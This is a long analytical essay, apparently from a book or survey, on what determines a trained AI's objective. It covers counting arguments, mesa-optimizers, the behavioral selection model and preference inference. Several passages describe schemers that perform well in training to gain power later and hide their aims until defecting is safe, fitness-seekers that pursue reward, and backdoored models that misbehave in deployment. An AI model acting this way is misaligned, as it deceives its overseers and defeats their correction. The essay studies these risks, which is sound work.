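Training also differs from drawing parameters at random, because it starts from one setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. This procedure is called *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD. Valle Pérez and colleagues make what they call an informal assumption that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the region of parameter space where the training error is zero. The 2023 preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* cites a comparison across many data sets and network designs in which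 SGD and random sampling found the same functions with about the same probabilities. It also reports a close match in the seven-input network. The match needn't be exact, since a tenfold or hundredfold bias from SGD itself would hardly matter against differences of many orders of magnitude. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), the London Institute's notice of a talk by Thomas Fink, announced a proof that in one exactly solvable layered machine, depth alone biases the outputs exponentially toward simple ones.

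This is good evidence about classifiers tested on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples. Whether large systems trained partly by reinforcement have an equally strong preference for simple *objectives* is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "simple" means for such a system.

### Length depends on the concepts a model already has

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, an appendix to a scenario about advanced AI, discusses a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere toward the top right. He lists three rules that fit the training equally well:

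- get the cheese;
- go to the top-right corner, and once there, get the cheese;
- get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner, and otherwise avoid it.

The network learned something like the second rule. When the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, the network walked past it on the way to the corner. The first rule is easily the shortest in English, so ranking the three by length would have predicted the wrong one. Perhaps a network that sees a grid of squares needs very little machinery to drift up and to the right, while seeking cheese takes a detector and a way of planning routes to whatever it detects. Kokotajlo concludes that the network's inductive biases must make some concepts easier to learn as goals, and calls predicting which ones "more an art than a science (if even that)".

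In the theory of description length, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. That amount matters little for descriptions of billions of bits. But if the translator takes thousands of bits and the descriptions of two objectives differ by only twenty, switching languages can easily reverse which one is shorter.

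For a trained model, the relevant language consists of the concepts it already has, which come mostly from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In a network that knows nothing about people, spelling out what counts as helping someone might take 5,000 bits, while "make the number in the corner go up" might take 50 (these figures are invented). Training would then strongly favor the second objective. But a model that has learned to predict text about people must already represent helpfulness in some form, so its objective only has to point to that concept. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits if all of them are equally easy to reach. If the model has shorter routes to the concepts it uses more often, a concept that comes up a thousand times as often might take 10 fewer bits, which again favors objectives that use it by a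 factor of about 1,000. The text a model reads in pretraining can thus change which objectives are easy to learn later. Researchers can test this by giving different starting models the same further training.

Pretraining favors unintended objectives in the same way. A model with a concept of helpfulness also has concepts of pleasing a grader, getting a high score, and the scheming machines in science fiction. Kokotajlo considers the possibility that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training locks one in, in which case stereotypes about AI in the pretraining text could become an AI's goals.

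Pointing is also difficult. Hubinger compares the problem to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, because that is usually its mother. The rule is short and almost always right, but it fails for a duckling raised by a human. A model that defers to its developers could likewise point at what a particular person says or what a particular computer records instead of what the developers mean, and telling these apart takes extra bits.

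Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that arguments from simplicity are often circular. If simplicity is measured in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then calling a hypothesis simple just means calling it likely, and our intuitions about simplicity no longer show which hypotheses are likely. The objection is fair against anyone who calls an objective simple because it sounds simple. Someone could answer it by measuring description lengths in a way that doesn't depend on knowing how training turned out, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did for their small network. No such measurement exists yet for objectives in large models.

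### The counting argument and its parody

The most disputed use of these ideas concerns *schemers*, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines as systems that do well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. In his talk, Hubinger explains why such systems are hard to catch. He imagines training so varied and demanding that only a system that fully understands what its developers want can do well. Systems with three different motives would then do well and behave the same in training. Some share the developers' aims, some want to do whatever the developers want, and some have another long-term goal and expect good behavior to keep them in use until they can pursue it.

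According to the counting argument, schemers are by far the largest of these groups. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer can have nearly any long-term goal (Hubinger mentions gold coins, stamps and paperclips), because almost all such goals give it the same reason to earn high reward during training. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

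Carlsmith sets out this strict version but prefers a looser one. In that version, there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is not especially principled. He estimates a probability of scheming of about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

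Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute fairly specific functions, while one that merely memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. More networks therefore memorize than generalize, so training should produce memorizers. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is about 430 million digits long. Practically none of these functions can add, yet trained networks do learn to add new pairs.

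Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The experimenters added a term to the training objective that rewarded failure on a separate set of examples, and got networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new data. These networks often lay close in parameter space to ones that did well on new data. Ordinary training, without the added term, still produced a network with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data.

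Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule gives different results depending on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, a die has six faces, which suggests a probability of one sixth for each, but it also has a continuous range of orientations, and giving those equal probability would imply that the die often comes to rest on a corner.

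*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at right angles at a random point along that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disk. Each method treats a different quantity as uniformly random. The phrase "a random chord" doesn't specify which quantity to use, and "a random goal" has the same ambiguity.

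### Counting parameter settings instead

Defenders of the counting argument, including Hubinger, replied that the parody relies on the wrong count. Training searches through parameter settings, so the relevant count is the number of settings that produce each outcome. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complex one.

In the addition example, with an idealized memory of N bits, each of the 19,999 possible sums takes about 14.3 bits to store, so a network that memorizes all 992 answers uses about 14,200 bits for them. At most about 2^(N−14,200) settings memorize the answers. This total covers every possible behavior on other inputs, because the free bits determine that behavior. If a procedure for addition takes 2,000 bits, about 2^(N−2,000) settings add correctly, which is 2^12,200 times as many as memorize. The count now predicts that the network will generalize. A larger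 network has the same number of extra free bits in both cases, so the ratio stays the same and the count no longer predicts that bigger networks memorize more.

So counting can still be used as a method, but it doesn't follow that most of the systems that do well in training are schemers. A comment under Belrose and Pope's post explains why someone might think so. In the same terms, suppose that a capable system has a 20-bit slot that holds its goal. If the system does well because it wants to be helpful, all 20 bits must be set to encode "helpfulness". If it plans far ahead and understands that it is in training, any other goal would lead to the same good behavior, so the bits can take any value. On this reasoning, schemers outnumber helpful systems by about a million to one.

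That lead disappears if scheming takes enough extra machinery. A schemer has to work out when it is safe to stop cooperating, and hide its real aim until then. If this takes 30 more bits than being helpful does, helpfulness is ahead by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. The result depends on the difference between two lengths that nobody has measured.

The two sides make opposite guesses about whether the biases of training favor a schemer. According to Hubinger, a schemer needs hardly any extra parameters, because it works out what the developers want each time from its general knowledge instead of storing it. This takes more computation, so a bias toward fast computation would count against a schemer. Belrose and Pope think the actual biases of networks point away from scheming, though they argue this only briefly. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long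 chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They also favor functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming. The comment's reply to arguments of this kind is that training must already have built most of the machinery for scheming if the system under discussion can already plan and deceive.

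Proponents of the counting argument still have to show that real training favors goals that occupy more parameter volume when it shapes large agents. They also have to show that a trained system has something like a goal slot, whose contents could change while everything else stayed the same. Belrose and Pope strongly doubt that such a slot exists. They argue that keeping a general planner ready for any possible goal takes a lot of resources, and that networks usually gain more by specializing.

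Belrose and Pope's argument also has a gap, because the new sums that the addition network got right were the same kind of problem as the old ones. The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues likewise did well on new levels, as long as the coin was at the right end. Good results on held-out examples show that training avoids functions that behave erratically on new inputs, but neither "get the coin" nor "go right" is erratic. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning must be strongly biased toward generalizing as people want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. That argument covers the situations in which people have used deep learning and noticed the results. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25 percent. The two figures cover somewhat different cases, and neither was calculated.

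A comparison in the discussion under the 2026 post could support either side. The post's author suggests that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. But mice have legs because evolution selected for them. Counting possibilities is a poor guide when a strong selection process is at work, so it is necessary to ask what training selects for.

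### Reward shapes a policy without having to become its goal

It is tempting to say that reinforcement learning selects for wanting reward. The researcher Alex Turner argued against this in an essay with the title *Reward is not the optimization target*, and the mechanics are on his side. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, each update to the parameters θ after taking action a in state s is

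change in θ = step size × return × (gradient of log π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable, and the return decides how far to move in that direction. In the corridor, a round that ends at the coin makes "right" more probable in the cells the agent passed through. A round that never reaches the coin has a return of zero and changes nothing. The reward enters only as a multiplier in the developers' calculation. The corridor agent doesn't receive it as an input, and it could become excellent at the task without representing reward in any way.

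Turner compares reward to a chisel that cuts habits and preferences into the agent. Which ones it cuts depends on what the agent was doing when the reward arrived. Belrose and Pope similarly describe REINFORCE as a kind of imitation learning, in which the agent copies its own attempts that went better than expected and moves away from those that went worse.

Kokotajlo compares AI systems with humans. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and learning within a lifetime reinforces whatever triggers certain signals in the brain. But few people care mainly about spreading their genes or triggering those signals. They care about things that correlated with both, such as friends, careers or honesty. The closest human equivalent of an agent that pursues its own reinforcement may be a heroin addict.

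Turner's argument shows that training a system with reward doesn't imply that the system wants reward. A particular system might still come to want it, and Kokotajlo gives the main reason to expect this of very capable ones. He writes that for a system that understands its situation, "the best way to get reinforced is to try to get reinforced". If a system aims at anything other than a high score, that aim will conflict with a high score in some training episodes. A system obsessed with its score will do better in those episodes, so training will push toward the obsession.

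Kokotajlo then lists several weaknesses in this reasoning. The developers' scoring may be accurate enough that such conflicts never occur in training, or occur too rarely to have much effect before training ends. Developers could also deliberately offer high reward for something plainly forbidden, and they would notice a system that always did it. Hubinger adds that "reward" could mean the result of a mathematical formula or the charge in some transistors, and both are awkward to specify for a model whose concepts are mostly about people and things. He also expects developers to create situations in which the recorded number conflicts with people's wishes, and to reward the system for following the wishes.

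### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, puts these arguments into one framework. It uses the term *cognitive pattern* for any computation in a system that influences the system's actions. Its central idea is that training produces the cognitive patterns that lead to behavior that gets those same patterns selected. A *motivation* is a cognitive pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about a particular result. Calling a pattern a motivation is a way to predict behavior and doesn't imply that the system stores its goal in a separate part.

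To use the model, one draws a graph of causes and effects. For example, an AI that writes code might earn reward for passing tests and for a good score from an automatic reviewer. The AI's patterns cause actions, which cause tests to pass and the reviewer to approve. Those results cause reward, which causes the training algorithm to strengthen the patterns behind the actions. The strengthened patterns then have influence in deployment, when people use the AI, and so affect the world in the long run. A candidate motivation is fit if acting on it leads, along these arrows, to its own influence in deployment. One can often judge this from where the motivation's aim lies on the graph, without knowing what the AI would do in detail.

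| What the system aims at | Place on the graph | Why it does well in training | When no one is scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, or being selected (*fitness-seeker*) | The last steps before influence | Aiming at reward brings reward | Hard to predict, as there is no reward to seek |
| More paperclips in ten years (*schemer*) | After influence | It needs influence first, so it earns reward as a means | Works toward paperclips |
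| Passing tests, tidy code and a pleased reviewer, in some mixture (*kludge*) | Before reward | Each part usually leads to reward, and training adjusts the mixture | Keeps to the mixture, even where the parts no longer serve the user |
| Code that does what the user needs | Beside the path to reward | Only as well as the others, and only if the scoring never departs from it | Helps the user |

The three unintended cases can do equally well for different reasons. A fitness-seeker's goal is something that causes it to be selected. A schemer's goal is something that happens only if it is selected, so it has as much reason as the fitness-seeker to earn reward. A kludge has neither goal, but its mixture of smaller aims can add up to nearly the same actions if training has adjusted the weights well. Turner's habits and preferences belong in this group. The fourth row is the intended objective.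 Flaws in the scoring put it at a disadvantage, just as the honest reporter lost points because of the bugs the engineer overlooked.

Under this model, a motivation that regularly lowers reward in training should lose influence, and changing what earns reward should change which motivations survive. A toy calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose one motivation starts 1,000 times as influential as another, an advantage of about 10 bits, but each update cuts its relative influence by 1 percent. After 1,000 updates, its relative influence has been multiplied by 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and the other motivation is ahead by more than 20 to 1. If the two motivations instead recommend different actions in only one of the 1,000 updates, the first loses 1 percent once and is still ahead by 990 to 1. Gradient descent doesn't follow this simple rule, but the example shows why Kokotajlo's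 point about rare conflicts matters.

If two motivations always earn the same reward, training does not change their relative odds, however long it runs. This is Bayes' rule for functions that fit the data, with reward in place of correct answers. Fitness-seekers, schemers and good kludges can all earn close to the maximum reward, so the model needs a prior to choose among them, such as a preference for short descriptions, quick computation, or the concepts that pretraining made prominent. Kokotajlo makes the same point about unfamiliar situations, where reward no longer constrains what the system does and the prior determines its behavior.

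The order in which a system learns things may matter too. Hubinger describes a world of high *path dependence*, where the outcome depends on the route that training takes. In his account, the system first picks up crude aims, such as collecting gold coins in the current episode, and later comes to understand what its training rewards. It could then do much better by acting on this understanding. Training might get it to do so by replacing the crude aims with the right one, but that takes many careful corrections. Extending the crude aims into the far future is a smaller change, and it gives the system a reason to behave perfectly now, because it wants gold coins forever. Gradient descent tends to follow the steepest improvement, so Hubinger expects it to make the smaller change. Afterward, all long-term aims lead to the same behavior and earn the same reward, so training no longer alters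 them, except through any general pressure toward simpler parameters.

This account is plausible but unproven. It requires that a system's time horizon be easy to lengthen without changing the rest of the system, and Hubinger presents it as one of two possibilities. In the other, which he thinks is slightly more likely, similar training runs converge on much the same simple solution, and the prior matters more than the path training takes. He also says that nobody understands these biases very well.

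Forecasters can disagree widely about which goals a given training process favors. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each read the same description of how developers had trained an imagined AI that does the work of a research engineer, and estimated which goals would feature prominently in it. They could give high probabilities to several goals at once, since a system might mix them. Kokotajlo put the probability of reinforcement as a goal at 50 percent, and his colleagues put it at 5 and 20. For proxies, meaning aims that correlated with reward in training, the estimates were 50, 80 and 50.

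## The view that a model's internal structure fixes its objective

The second answer is that a trained system's inner workings determine its objective. Arguments about inductive bias give only the odds that training will produce a certain kind of agent, while any particular agent already works one way or another. Two agents with identical training records can still differ in how they choose their actions, and on this view that difference gives them different objectives.

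### The objective inside a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed this view for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible plans, outputs or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates the resulting positions is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but it is not an optimizer, since the cap itself runs no search.

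A training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through parameter settings. Sometimes the network it finds also runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion its search uses to choose among options. Training finds a criterion that leads to good results, without anyone writing it down. Once training ends, the network's actions depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the training objective. For example, if an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, its mesa-objective could be reaching doors or reaching red things.

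Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from what the system does. Everything has a behavioral objective, even a brick, because one can always write a reward of 1 for doing what the brick does. The behavioral objective is also ambiguous, because the same behavior can fit several objectives. Suppose one network plans with the original coin reward and another with the reshaped reward that seemed to favor the middle cell. If they discount at the same rate, no test of their behavior could tell them apart, but they score plans with different numbers, so on the structural view they have different mesa-objectives.

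In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this strict definition "very mechanistic", in contrast to accounts on which a system has goals if describing it as having goals predicts its behavior well. Ngo and colleagues offer a looser definition, on which a policy plans toward *internally represented goals* if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Those outcomes are its goals.

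Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent called PlaNet, which has three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the world from the agent's observations, one predicts the state that follows an action, and one predicts the reward in a state. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the totals to refine its plan. If the reward part has learned to respond robustly to some outcome, that outcome is one of PlaNet's goals. A single network without separate parts could do the same if its parameters implicitly encoded outcomes, predictions and plans. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing networks of this kind do so.

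### Three networks in the corridor

On either version of this view, a network has an objective only if it represents an outcome, uses that representation to choose actions, and would choose differently if the representation changed. Suppose three networks have trained in the five-cell corridor and all step right twice. The *habit network* stores "step right" for every cell and does not score cells. The *coin network* and the *wall network* both predict the cell where each two-step plan ends and take the plan whose final cell scores highest. The coin network gives a score of 1 to a cell that holds the coin, and the wall network gives a score of 1 to a cell with a wall immediately to its right.

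| Plan from the middle cell | Coin network, coin at the right end | Wall network, coin at the right end | Coin network, coin at the left end | Wall network, coin at the left end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In training, the two networks give the same plans the same scores, but they calculate those scores differently, and would do so even if nobody ever moved the coin. According to the structural view, this difference in calculation is enough to give them different objectives now.

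An experimenter who could edit the networks could tell them apart without moving the coin. Suppose the coin network keeps an internal record of the coin's position, and the experimenter changes the record from the rightmost cell to the leftmost. The network would walk left, although the coin is still on the right. The wall network might keep the same kind of record, perhaps because the coin helps it predict when a round will end, but changing the record would not alter its path. A network can therefore represent the coin without having the coin as its objective.

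Edits can also separate a goal from a belief. Changing the recorded position makes the coin network go to the wrong place, though it still seeks coins. If the score for coins is changed from 1 to 0, the network's map stays correct but it no longer prefers one plan to another. Observers often can't tell a mistaken belief from an unintended goal by behavior alone, as the medical example showed, but they can do so easily when a network keeps the two in separate parts.

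This view oddly implies that a system could go for the coin in every possible corridor without having a mesa-objective. Suppose an engineer ran the coin network in every corridor and copied its moves into a table. A system that only looked up its next move in the table would make the same moves as the network, but it would not be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Anyone who thinks that goals are just dispositions to act will take this as a reason to reject the definition. In practice, the two views give different answers less often than this example suggests, because a table with a separate entry for each case soon becomes too large to store. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a general procedure for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn through a long maze. A learning process that favors short descriptions might therefore find the procedure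 even from a single long maze.

### Desires as representations that motivate

Philosophers of mind have a similar theory about people, called *representationalism* about desire. As *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes it, someone desires an outcome if and only if they have a mental representation of it that motivates them to bring it about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave three conditions for a theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. The states it posits must be *semantically evaluable*, meaning they are about something and can match or fail to match the world. They must have causal powers. And ordinary generalizations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them, for example that someone who wants a thing and thinks an action will bring it about tends to take that action. The coin network's scoring rule seems to meet all three conditions in a simple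 form.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems already have desires in this sense. They discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in ordinary English. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the language model along with a summary of the agent's important memories, and the model wrote plans that the agent carried out. The agent invited every resident and worked their suggestions into the party. The stored sentence describes an outcome and helps cause the agent's behavior, and one can predict that behavior by assuming that the agent wants the outcome.

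The Smallville agent is an unusually easy case because its goal is a line of text that anyone can read or delete. It tells us less about what training puts inside a network, since the goal came from the person who wrote the agent's description. The language model had to learn to act on such descriptions, and we still face the original question of whether it has a further objective in doing so, such as carrying out instructions or continuing a story about a party.

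Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about language models. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but consider it an open question whether those representations guide action the way beliefs and desires do. They expect representationalists to settle this more easily than people who judge by behavior, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that even perfect access of this kind may be neither necessary nor sufficient, because telling one mental state from another often requires watching a system act in many settings.

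### Networks with no goal inside

The structural view gives a definite answer only if the network represents a goal, and a network may do well without representing one. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, noting that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a search process. Writing in 2019, they also thought that for many models of the time, most of the optimization happened during training and produced a network of finely tuned *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a similar finding about Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some researchers think it chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules, even though it keeps an internal model of the board.

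Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to suggest when a search becomes worthwhile. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training can spend P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs training f(x) bits. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. The optimization available in each situation is therefore

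(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that training uses 500 of them to produce a search that provides 10 bits. With 10 kinds of situation, training without a search provides 100 bits for each, and training with one provides 50 + 10 = 60, so tuned rules do better. With 1,000 kinds, the rules get 1 bit each, while the search gives 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The two are equal at 50 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the formula is a toy model. It assumes that no two situations have anything in common, and it doesn't determine which objective the search would use.

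Ngo and colleagues likewise expect goal representations to become more common, because planning toward a goal is often an efficient way to use limited data and matters most in tasks where actions have delayed effects. Both arguments are about what training would favor, and neither shows that any particular network has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a search gives a system a coherent objective, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

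A defender of the structural view can accept all this and say that a bundle of heuristics has no objective. That position is consistent, but in practice someone still has to distinguish such bundles from systems that do have objectives. Hubinger and colleagues warned that this would be hard without a precise definition of an optimizer or good tools for looking inside networks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that there is still no established method that reliably attributes goals to AI agents.

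### What an internal feature means

If a network does have a goal representation, a harder problem is determining what it represents. The descriptions of the coin network and the wall network above included labels, but a researcher who examines a real network finds only numbers. Suppose one of these numbers rises whenever a plan ends in the rightmost cell of the training corridor, and the network chooses the plan for which it is highest. The number might mean "coin", "right-hand end" or "where the round stops". All three occur together throughout training, so the recordings from training fit every label, and the representation is ambiguous in the same way as the agent's behavior. PlaNet has this problem even though its designers gave it a separate part for predicting reward. Ngo and colleagues note that it is unclear which representations that part learned.

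Friedman and Duede raise the same problem for *probes*, small classifiers trained to read some property off a network's internal activity. A probe may learn to tell true sentences from false ones, but "widely believed by experts" or "reasonable" would give the sentences nearly the same labels. The result also depends on the categories the researcher chooses, and probes of Othello-GPT give very different results when they sort the squares by "my turn" and "your turn" instead of by black and white.

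Theories of what mental representations refer to don't clearly settle the matter. On one theory, a representation's internal relations must mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that several different sets of things can share the same structure, so mirroring alone doesn't determine which of them the representation is about. In the training corridor, the coin's position and the right end's position have the same relations to every other cell.

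Another theory explains what an internal state represents by what selection favored. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution kept those states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a version on which the states therefore represent small, dark, moving things, but one could also hold that they represent flies. The same dispute arises over a network's feature for the right end, which training kept only because the right end had a coin. Either way, the theory makes what a state represents depend partly on history. Two networks with identical parameters could then have different objectives if they had trained on different tasks, so present structure would not be enough to fix the objective.

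Fodor's own theory bases a concept's meaning on which of its responses depend on others. A person's concept of a zebra may respond to a mule painted to look like one, but only because it responds to zebras, so it means "zebra". By the same reasoning, if the network's feature responds to the right end only because it responds to coins, it means "coin". Training never shows which response depends on the other, but the network's wiring may determine this, and an experimenter can try to find out.

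Interventions are the best reply to the objection because they can separate things that always go together in ordinary inputs. For example, researchers trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Probes could then read the state of each of the 64 squares from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But the list of moves determines the board, so a probe might have worked out the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never used such information. The researchers therefore edited the activity that seemed to stand for a particular square and left the list of moves alone. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have been relying on a list of moves that led to them.

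In the corridor, the equivalent test is to change the recorded position of the coin without changing the recorded position of the end wall. If the network keeps two records, the test shows which of them steers it. But training doesn't require two records. If one feature marks the rightmost cell for both purposes, writing that feature into the leftmost cell will send the network left whether its objective is the coin or the right-hand end. Editing a feature reveals its effects on later steps of the calculation. To learn what activates the feature, someone has to show the network a coin away from the right end and check whether the feature responds. This still requires a situation that distinguishes the two objectives, but it is easier and safer than the usual test because the experimenter can read the feature without letting the network act.

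As with tests of behavior, the result depends on which alternatives the experimenter thought of. The wall network scores cells by whether there is a wall immediately to the right. In the bent corridor, the cell at the bend has such a wall, so the network would stop there without reaching the right end. Someone who had labeled its feature "right-hand end" after testing it in straight corridors would have been wrong. The feature might also respond weakly to a coin on the left and to an empty right end. Further tests would then let the experimenter describe the feature more exactly, but neither label would be correct.

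### Goals that govern only part of the time

Even a clearly identified goal representation may not control everything a system does. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, which goes for the coin between gray walls and goes right between white ones, has a network that always represents the coin but uses the representation only in gray corridors. An experimenter who edited the coin's represented position in gray corridors would find that it determined every move, and might wrongly conclude that the coin was the network's objective everywhere.

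Ngo and colleagues allow for this, since by their definition a policy can learn several goals, some intended and some not, which may interact in complicated ways in new situations. They describe a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can find many ways to make money, it will probably count some of them as honest when we would not. Predicting what it does would therefore require knowing exactly what it counts as honest, in addition to correctly identifying both goals.

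Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. Small changes to a prompt can produce very different behavior, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing any one goal. One response they discuss is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals, so an instance playing chess has the goal of winning and no goals about poetry. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behavior. Internal evidence could help decide between these responses. A single representation of the user's approval that influenced the choice of both chess moves and lines of verse, so that changing it altered both, would favor a single goal, while separate representations with no common source would favor separate agents.

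The structural view can therefore accept that a model's goals alternate, if it counts whatever switches between them as part of the structure. In the gray-and-white network, the switch would be a component that responds to the color of the walls. A researcher who found it could predict the change in behavior without running the network in a white corridor, but would have to know to look for it. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the date as the signal. Later safety training often failed to remove this behavior in the largest models. Until the date changed, editing such a model to test whether it was trying to help would have tested only one of its two modes.

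## The view that there may be no definite objective yet

The structural view gives no answer for a network that represents no goal. The third answer starts with such networks. If the corridor agent is one of them, there may be no fact about whether it was pursuing the coin or the right end.

People who say this may have any of three claims in mind:

- Even a complete record of behavior does not determine an objective, because the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans.
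- A finite record of past cases does not determine which rule someone was following.
- A system's goals are whichever goals best explain its behavior, so if two explanations do equally well, there is no fact about which one is right.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. They also support the third answer to very different degrees.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. People make mistakes, so their actions are an unreliable guide to their wishes. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore describe a person with two parts. One is a reward function R. The other is a *planner* p, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all the person's skills and biases. The observed policy π is the result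 of applying one to the other:

p(R) = π

They then assume that the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, so more watching would add nothing. The only task left is to split π into p and R, and there are always several ways to do it. Here are three for the corridor, with a discount rate of 0.9.

| Planner | Reward | Why the agent steps right twice |
|---|---|---|
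| Rational (takes the plan with the highest return) | 1 for the coin | Going straight to the coin returns 0.9, the highest available |
| Anti-rational (takes the plan with the lowest return) | −1 for the coin | Going straight to the coin returns −0.9, the lowest available |
| Indifferent (ignores the reward and always does what this policy does) | 0 for everything | It would step right twice under any reward |

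Moving the coin does not distinguish these pairs, because they predict the same behavior in every situation. Suppose the agent goes wherever the coin is. When the coin is on the left, the rational and anti-rational planners both go left, and so does the indifferent planner, which copies the policy by definition. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this worse than the usual ambiguity about rewards, which an observer can often reduce by watching the agent in more environments. Potential shaping was harmless as long as the discount rate stayed the same, but here the agent loves coins in one account and hates them in another. A robot that tried to help the agent based on the second row would keep coins away from it.

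The agent that got stuck at the bend raises the same problem as the anti-rational planner, but in a less contrived form. Its behavior fits a perfect planner rewarded for stepping right, and it also fits a planner that never steps down and is rewarded for reaching the right end. These two pairs of planner and reward lead to different behavior only if the agent becomes a better planner and keeps its reward, a kind of change developers often make.

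### Why a preference for simplicity does not choose the right pair

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails for inferring objectives from behavior if "simple" means having a short description.

Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to a planner and a reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. Adding another short instruction, "ignore the reward and do this", to the policy gives the indifferent planner, which can be paired with a reward of zero. That pair is hardly longer than the policy, so it is close to the shortest pair possible. With invented figures, if the policy takes 1,000 bits, the first instruction 10 and the second 20, any pair that fits takes at least 990 bits, and the indifferent one takes at most 1,020.

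Two minus signs turn (p, R) into (−p, −R), and two more turn it back. Neither pair's description can therefore be much longer than the other's, so comparing their simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite.

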